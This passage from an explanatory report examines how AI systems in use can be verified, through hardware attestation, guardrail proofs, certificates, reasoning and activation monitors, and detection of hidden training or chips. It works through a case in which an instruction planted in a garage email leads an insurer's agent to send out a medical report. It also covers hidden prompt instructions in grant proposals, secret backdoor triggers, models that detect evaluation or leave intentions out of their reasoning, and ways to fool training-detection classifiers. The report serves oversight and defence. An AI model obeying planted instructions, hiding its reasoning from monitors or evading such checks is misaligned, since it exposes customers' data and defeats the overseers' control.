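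The customer also has to trust Amazon, which supplies both the hardware and the attestation. An operator could run the audit on several makers' TEEs and let each customer choose which to trust, but then a flaw in any of them could leak the model and the test questions.

In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs for the same purpose. The operator runs its private model on a set of public questions, proves each answer, and combines the proofs into a statement about the model's overall score. A customer can later ask for proof that the same weights produced the reply it received. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but the operator can see the questions in advance. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. Proofs have become much cheaper since. At the 6.4 cents Solberg estimates for a long request, proving 500 answers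 would cost about $32, once for each version of the model. A closed model would need a system that hides the weights, such as FlashProve, which can handle multiple-choice questions but not long claim files.

### Proving that a safeguard ran

An audit describes how a model behaved on test questions. Another approach is to prove that a safeguard checked the specific reply a customer received. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this for guardrails, programs that examine an agent's inputs, tool calls or replies and block those that break their rules.

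The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it. The developer then adds its own agent, which stays private and isn't part of the measurement. All of the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the wrapper. With each reply, the TEE can sign a statement that contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. A user can compile the published wrapper, compare its measurement with the signed one, and check the hash.

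Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and let Telegram users ask the agent for its proof. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the reply in 100, and the user's check caught every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25–38% slower. Signing took another 0.1 seconds, and checking the signature took 0.005 seconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, at 19.2 cents an hour, because the TEE has to hold the whole program in memory. That is about $140 a month instead of $8, which a business could easily afford.

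They warn that developers should not present the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. One guardrail they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a standard test set, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest developer can also download the same guardrail and test wordings until one gets through. In their example, an agent that sends financial news shows a valid proof and still misleads its readers. The agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to bypass the guardrail from inside the TEE, so they recommend letting developers add only prompts, not programs.

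The proof leaves another gap in Jin and colleagues' own set-up because Llama Guard ran on an outside service, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. A valid proof shows that the wrapper requested a verdict from that service, but not that the service used the real Llama Guard. They leave it to the user to decide whether to trust the outside services.

How much it helps to prove that a guardrail ran depends on the rule. If the insurer's guardrail blocks any single payment above €2,000, then proving that it ran on a payment comes very close to proving that the payment obeyed the limit, provided that the agent has no other way to pay. But a guardrail meant to recognise unfair treatment of customers can be wrong half the time even if it always runs.

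### A public agency that has to keep its criteria secret

Bicakci's design for grant applications, whose signed decision records were described earlier, combines several of these ideas. A funding agency uses a language model to help score proposals. If applicants knew the model and the scoring rules, they could tailor their proposals to the model, so the agency keeps both secret. But a rejected applicant may reasonably ask whether the agency used the rules it had announced and whether the model read the whole proposal.

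When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes of the approved model, scoring rules, prompt and software, and puts the list in a public log so that it can't later claim to have approved something else. For each proposal, it hashes the original file and then cleans the text. Applicants may hide instructions to the model, such as an order to give the top score, in white text or in the document's metadata. The software removes these and records what it found. A TEE scores the cleaned text and signs the record, and a human panel makes the decision.

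If an applicant appeals, the appeal board hashes the file that the applicant submitted and compares it with the record. It repeats the cleaning to see whether the agency left out anything relevant, and checks that the model and rules match the published list. It then checks that the scores are unaltered and that the trusted timestamp is earlier than the appeal. The board can do this without revealing the rules to the applicant. These checks would show whether the agency had used last year's rules by mistake or had changed a score after the TEE signed it.

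The checks wouldn't reveal bad rules. Bicakci cites research in which a language model's scores partly agreed with experts' scores but varied with a proposal's length, its framing and the applicant's institution. A model with these biases would still pass every check. The agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to hold it. The design is a proposal with no prototype or measurements. The cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the board has to rely on the agency's logs and on being able to repeat the step.

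### Who may assess

A certificate must come from an assessor that the verifier has reason to believe. Under the AI Act, national authorities designate organisations called notified bodies to carry out official assessments. The Digital Omnibus adds a list of codes for what each body is competent to assess, including a code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies such as agents. For 18 months from July 2026, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI in those products, under certain conditions.

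However, few systems will need a notified body. Among the uses on the Act's high-risk list, only biometric systems currently require one. The company that sells the insurance pricing system would assess the system itself, so a certificate under the Act would add little assurance beyond the operator's own claims.

For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment and delegates the work to notified bodies. The provider pays, but the Commission can immediately withdraw the work from a body that does it badly, which should reduce the temptation to assess providers leniently. For software to recognise an assessor automatically, the authority would also have to certify the assessor's signing key and state what the assessor may test. The certificate could include the new codes.

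### Which changes void a certificate

A hash changes if anyone alters a single byte, but the legal test is whether a change is significant. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties start stays exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

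A workable rule might void the certificate when the weights, prompt or safeguards change, and require a short retest when the operator updates the inference software. If every change voided the certificate, operators would put off security fixes to keep it. If only new weights did, it would have stayed valid despite both the prompt change that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 and the compiler bug of 2025.

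Automatic audits make frequent retests practical, but they also let an operator keep submitting models until one passes. In the example above, a model that wrongly refuses exactly 2% of claims has a 2.8% chance of passing. If an operator submitted 20 slightly different versions of it, each tested on fresh claims, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would pass. The assessor can guard against this by logging the model's hash before each test starts, so that failed attempts stay visible.

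Hashes don't detect changes in how a system is used. CERRE points out that applying a system in a new setting can move it into a stricter legal category. If the insurer started using its claims model to price health policies, every hash would still match the certificate, even though the certificate no longer covered the model's use.

### How a withdrawal reaches users

An assessor may need to withdraw a certificate early if its test contained a mistake, someone finds an attack that defeats the model's safeguards, or the TEE has a flaw. Schnabl and colleagues address the last case by including the TEE's software in the attestation, so that verifiers can stop accepting a vulnerable version.

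The assessor can withdraw a certificate by adding it to a revocation list that the insurer's software fetches, as with identity certificates, or by issuing certificates that last a day and no longer renewing them. A browser that finds a revoked certificate can refuse to open the page, but an insurer with 3,000 claims waiting needs staff or a second approved model to take over. For a high-risk system, withdrawal could also give the insurer reason to think the system poses a risk, in which case Article 26 would require it to stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. People whose claims the model has already refused won't learn of the withdrawal unless the insurer writes to them.

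### Do certificates reward what is easy to measure?

Critics can object that certificates push operators towards whatever the test measures. A model can meet the limit on wrongful refusals by approving every claim, including fraudulent ones. Keeping the test questions secret stops an operator from training on those exact questions, but not on hundreds of similar ones. Customers may also read more into a pass than the assessor intended. Jin and colleagues raise this risk about their own system, where a valid proof can lead people to trust an agent that hasn't earned it.

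Defenders of attestation can reply that outsiders already have to trust the test scores operators advertise. Attestation stops an operator from inventing those scores or earning them with a different model, and it doesn't make them any narrower. An assessor can also test for opposite mistakes together, so that a model that approves everything fails for approving fraud. The assessor can also replace the questions at each renewal.

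The reply works best for harms that someone has already thought to count. It is weaker for qualities such as fairness, where people disagree about what to count. A signed number may also make a poor measure look more authoritative than it is. The insurer could partly correct for this by comparing the certified error rate with the results of customers' appeals. If the assessor found 1% of refusals wrong and appeals overturned 10%, the difference might only mean that people with strong cases appeal more often, but the assessor would have a reason to read some of the appealed cases before renewing the certificate.

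## What verified identity leaves unknown about behaviour

An assessor chooses its test questions in advance, but an agent in use reads documents that no assessor has seen. Suppose an insurer's agent is arranging a customer's car repair after a crash and has her whole file, including a medical report on her injured back. A garage emails an estimate, but a fraudster has broken into the garage's mailbox and added an instruction to send the medical report to an "approved assessor" at a given address before booking. The agent emails the report to that address.

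Every check described so far would pass.

| Evidence | What it would show | Why it raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent certificate | The insurer's own agent sent the email, and it may send email | Both are true |
| Hardware attestation | The machine started with the approved software, weights and prompt | The estimate arrived later, as ordinary input |
| Proof that the guardrail ran | The guardrail examined the email before it left | The guardrail looks for abusive or dangerous text, and this is a polite email |
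| Repeated computation or mathematical proof | The approved model wrote this email from this input | The fraudster's line was part of the input |
| Log and receipt | The text, recipient and time, unaltered | Nothing in the record marks the recipient as wrong |

This evidence becomes useful after the customer complains, when investigators can use the log to find the estimate and the certificate to see whose agent it was. But by then the fraudster has the report. Jin and colleagues warn that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof of safety, and the same is true of every row in the table.

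A narrow rule allowing medical reports to go only to addresses on the insurer's list would have stopped the email. Software can enforce such a rule, and a TEE can prove that the software did so. But the insurer would have had to think of this rule beforehand, along with rules for all the other mistakes an agent might make.

### The same weights in different surroundings

Checking the weights could not have revealed a fault here, because the outcome depended on what the model read and which tools it had. With a tool for looking up approved assessors, the same model might have noticed that the address was missing. Ansari observes that an agent's abilities can come from the surrounding software as much as from the model.

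The model in the insurer's case was sound, but *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can also present valid identity documents while running a compromised model. The paper argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough, and calls for "capability attestation" as well.

Some researchers therefore want to attest actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open gap. It suggests that a TEE could sign each entry in an agent's log, with proof that someone authorized to approve the action did so. Existing TEEs are hard to adapt to this because agents need a lot of memory, stream their replies and can behave differently given the same input.

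*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a design for AI agents on supercomputers. AEGIS derives limits on an agent's behaviour from its authorised job, and attests whether the agent's observed actions stayed within them. It also compares agents on the same cluster, which could reveal agents working together. If the job was "get this car repaired for up to €2,000", sending a medical report would fall outside it. But if the job included sending reports to assessors, AEGIS would also need information about which assessors were genuine.

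### Inputs that nobody tried

The insurer could test its agent on misleading documents before using it. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how little a test can reveal when dangerous inputs are rare in testing but common in use.

The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of replies. If a share ε of test inputs triggers the bad behaviour, the chance that m tests all miss it is

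(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose one test document in 10,000 contains a planted instruction, and the insurer runs 500 tests. There is a 95% chance that none of them contains one. In that case, an agent that always obeys planted instructions would get the same results as an agent that never does. The insurer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering at least one planted instruction.

Srivastava turns this into a limit on any method of estimating risk from such tests. If a share δ of inputs in real use are triggers, and L is the difference in the agent's average harm between triggers and other inputs, then in the worst case the estimate will be wrong by an average of at least

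(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If fraudsters plant instructions in 1% of the documents the agent reads, and the agent always obeys them, L is 1 and the limit is about 0.24 percentage points. That is large when the true rate of harm could be either 0% or 1%.

The result applies to testers who draw their inputs at random. A tester who suspects planted instructions can write hundreds of them, and Srivastava's limit for testers who choose their own inputs is about 100 times smaller in this example. His third result, which is more worrying, is that someone who controls a model could give it a trigger that works like a digital signature. The model could easily recognise the trigger, but nobody without the secret could feasibly produce it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing would find it.

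Rao and colleagues note in their March 2026 study that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

Srivastava proposes looking inside the model while it handles real inputs. With a detector that is right 90% of the time on both triggers and other inputs, about 1.5 million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. An operator with 10 million conversations a day would collect that many in under four hours. An insurer with 2,000 claims a month would need 64 years, so this evidence has to come from the operator.

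### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text for signs of trouble. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for such monitoring to work, and one thing developers should disclose about each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What to disclose |
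|---|---|---|
| The model has to write out complex reasoning | It reasons internally instead | Access for outside experts to the raw text, and details of the model's design |
| People can read the text | It drifts into a private shorthand | A score for legibility |
| The text reflects the real computation | The model makes up a justification afterwards | Scores on tests of faithfulness |
| The monitor notices harm | The monitor is weak, or the model evades it | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
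| The text adds something to watching the actions | It is too thin to help | The gap between monitors with and without the text |

After a hacking incident involving AI agents at OpenAI and the model-hosting site Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. But in September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. Training can add to the problem, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway.

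Davies and Bearman audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October. None of the three had reported on all five conditions, but at least one of them had reported on each condition. The figures come mainly from private tests that outsiders can't repeat, so they want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat the audit. They hope that disclosure will put pressure on developers to keep reasoning readable. GPT-6 Astra casts some doubt on this, because OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning had become less readable, drew criticism and released it anyway.

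*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that these conditions do not always hold together. In its first study, three open-weight models looked for security flaws in code. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the reference answer. For one of the models, the jury agreed with human graders on 42% of the analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have agreed with them on 53%. Across all three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously accepted one that blamed a nonexistent security flaw on stray null characters, although the functions in question all stop at the same null character.

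When the researchers removed a pattern in the model's internal numbers linked to identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning mattered to the answer. The jury failed because it wasn't a good enough monitor to judge the reasoning, so its failure does not show that the reasoning was unfaithful.

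In the second study, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. A rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well, so there was no evidence that the reasoning had helped the monitor. Seven analyses of the model's internals also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about oversight should label each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. An operator that told the insurer "we monitor our agent's reasoning" would then have to add whether it had tested the monitor on new cases and what baseline it had used for comparison.

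The insurer could rarely run such a monitor itself. When Ansari checked in May 2026, OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can leave out the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs.

Faithful, readable reasoning might not have prevented the email either. The agent would presumably have written that the estimate warranted the report and that it was following the procedure. A monitor would have had to doubt the estimate to see a problem.

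### Reading the model's activations

Another kind of monitor skips the text and reads the model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations from harmful and harmless examples. For a list of activations a, a simple probe computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where w and b are numbers learned from the examples. A score near 1 suggests harm. This costs very little because the model computes the activations anyway.

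*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes probes that score a reply while the model is still writing it. A single odd token could cause a false alarm, so the method uses a moving average of the scores. If each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest score, one token with a score of 1 after a run of zeros raises the average only to 0.1, but ten in a row raise it to about 0.65. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

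An operator could run a probe inside the same TEE as the model and send the customer a signed score, much as Jin and colleagues' TEE signs a statement that a guardrail ran. The customer would learn which probe ran and what score it produced without seeing the weights or activations. Ansari found no major provider that offered customers activation monitoring through its API.

Rounding differences between machines are a smaller obstacle for probes than for repeated computation. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that they do little harm to probes applied to a fixed prompt, so an operator can train a probe on one set-up and use it on another. The differences can still change the words a model generates, in which case the probe is applied to a different text.

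There is also evidence against relying on probes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) studied probes for hallucinations, in which a model makes something up. In models with more than 410 million weights, the model's confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. Using the probe's findings to steer the activations away from an error failed in all seven models tested. The one clear advantage of probes was that they can flag a problem before the model has written anything, which matters a good deal for an agent about to send a medical report. But there is no reason to expect a probe trained to recognise requests for weapons to react to the email, so the insurer would need one trained on planted instructions.

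### Telling what a chip is used for

Regulators and treaty inspectors want to know whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. Reading the data to find out would expose customers' conversations and the developer's methods. Two 2026 studies try to distinguish training from running by using physical measurements instead.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The researchers trained it on recordings from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, and it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. They then spent five rounds trying to evade it, for instance by mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest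 disguised workloads. In the ordinary test, the classifier also wrongly flagged 3% of work that wasn't training, which would mean about 300 false alarms in a check of 10,000 GPUs that weren't training. If the operator owns the machines, the chips also need protection that stops the operator from faking the readings.

A power meter outside the building avoids that last problem. In large training runs, all the chips compute at once and then exchange results, about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The rhythm drifts because one slow chip holds up the rest. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) track the drifting rhythm with a method borrowed from sonar. With at least two meter readings a second, they detected 96% or more of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding them. The false-alarm rate was 1% for each five-minute window,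 or about three false alarms a day at a site without training.

Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding training worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It hid training in up to 73% of windows, but over a whole day the meter still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, training this way needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. These figures are encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation rather than a real data centre. The method also detects training only by its rhythm, so other work with the same rhythm would set it off.

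Physical measurements can reveal private information. Rahman and Tajdari cite research that worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and a system that uses more detailed chip readings to distinguish families of models. An inspector with a sensitive enough meter might therefore learn trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that the chip keep detailed records and convert them into the simple statement the inspector needs, such as "this was inference". Where that isn't possible, an inspector could read the records in a supervised room and leave with only what they can remember. The proposal leaves some problems open, including how to stop an operator from bringing in the results of extra computing disguised as training data.

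### Machines that nobody has declared

All of this concerns machines the inspector knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as violations require less computing.

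Koopmanschap and Barten's figures come largely from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, but the facilities it has located house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

| Size of site, in NVIDIA H100 chips or their equivalent | Power | What an observer would see |
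|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of that size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |

A classifier for satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed every site below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the owners are actively hiding them.

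Even the smallest row matters, because the container could hold the 100 GPUs from the earlier example. Those GPUs were the hidden 1% of a data centre and could reach a treaty's limit in about 116 days.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that a seabed site with 100,000 chips is technically possible and might be impossible to find once it is running. But large training runs need many hands-on repairs, and satellites watching cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would probably detect the construction or the maintenance. An underground site would be easier to maintain and harder to spot during construction.

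Proposals for verifying agreements between states combine many weak sources of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers that rely on security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. It adds inspections, cameras and information from data centre suppliers. To look for hidden rooms, inspectors would check a facility's design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, as in the START nuclear treaties, and rates this as feasible within two years. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), chips whose use nobody can verify must be switched off, and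 inspectors keep checking that they stay off.

Switching chips off is crude but reliable, because it doesn't depend on a classifier or a chip maker's key, but it works only on chips the inspectors have found. Tracking new chips is more promising than searching for old ones, since one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced processors and only three companies make the memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's tracking, which may be the hardest part.

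### Twenty mechanisms and a hostile operator

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. He started with 27 candidates and kept those supported by both research and the documentation of four large providers. He scored each from 1 (the technology is already in commercial use) to 4 (it is little more than an idea), choosing the higher number when in doubt. Fifteen mechanisms scored 1, but a regulator could not necessarily rely on them, because the score only requires that a provider already use the underlying technology for some purpose, such as billing.

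He then rated each mechanism against twelve opponents, who differ in role and resources. The table shows how many mechanisms he rated adequate against users and operators.

| Opponent's resources | Against a user | Against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| High, such as a state's | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms as inadequate against an operator with a state's resources and three as partly effective: hardware attestation, signed tool calls and limits on how many requests a customer can send. Most of the seventeen depend on a company's platform, which a state can avoid by running models on its own machines.

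Ansari reports most of the method's weaknesses himself. He scored the twenty mechanisms alone. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, rescored seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven items, one changed score would move the 0.74 by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the ratings of how well each mechanism withstands different opponents, so the finding about states is one person's judgement. Some of those ratings look odd. For example, hardware attestation is rated adequate against an operator with medium resources but not against one with few, although a defence that stops a stronger opponent should also stop a weaker one.

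The zero also partly reflects what providers offered in May 2026. Ansari rates mathematical proofs inadequate against a state because no provider offered them, not because a state could forge one. Anthropic and its partners have since released a working prototype, so his estimate of five to ten years for this technology may be too pessimistic. Better proofs still wouldn't reveal machines the state hides, so the finding probably holds for an operator that refuses to cooperate, despite these objections.

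### Models with no outside operator

If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, it would be its own operator. It could check the developer's signature, keep its own logs and know exactly what it was running, but the agent could still follow the planted instruction.

When a model runs on a private machine, there is nobody to ask for evidence. Ansari points out that such a model has no shared monitoring, and that the controls that work best on cloud platforms, such as customer accounts, filters and suspension, lose their effectiveness. The owner can also remove the model's safety training by fine-tuning it. As a fallback, Ansari proposes governing the hardware, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis, and it is hard to imagine a treaty that counted every gaming computer.

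The remaining place to check identity is where the model connects to someone else's system. A garage can refuse agents without a signature, and a bank can ask who is behind a payment, whatever software the other side uses. These checks don't prevent harm that needs no one's permission, such as help with a weapon or a stream of fraudulent emails.

### When identity is enough

Many uses may not need evidence about behaviour. Customers use a garage without knowing how its mechanics think. They want to know which garage did the work, and they expect it to pay if the brakes fail. If the insurer's agent books the wrong repair for €1,740, the garage can cancel it or the insurer can cover the loss, and a certificate and an accurate log are enough to settle who owes what. Requiring proof of good behaviour would cost more than the mistakes, and small operators would find that proof hardest to supply.

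This argument assumes that someone notices the harm, that money can repair it, and that the operator has the money. The second assumption fails for the leaked medical report, since no payment can make it confidential again. The third could fail for an agent that controlled a power station, which could cause more damage than its operator could pay for. Accountability can also discourage honesty, because people who expect punishment tend to keep quiet. Ansari cites a proposal to address this by copying aviation, which separates accident reporting from questions of liability and has an independent body investigate.

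For uses like these, people need some evidence about behaviour before the harm occurs, and the available evidence is incomplete. Probes miss behaviour they weren't trained to detect, and models' reasoning is becoming harder to read. An operator can compensate by giving the agent less power. If a claims handler had to approve every email that contained a medical report, the insurer would depend less on predicting what its agent will do. Without a list of genuine assessors and enough time to check it, however, the handler would also approve the fraudster's address.
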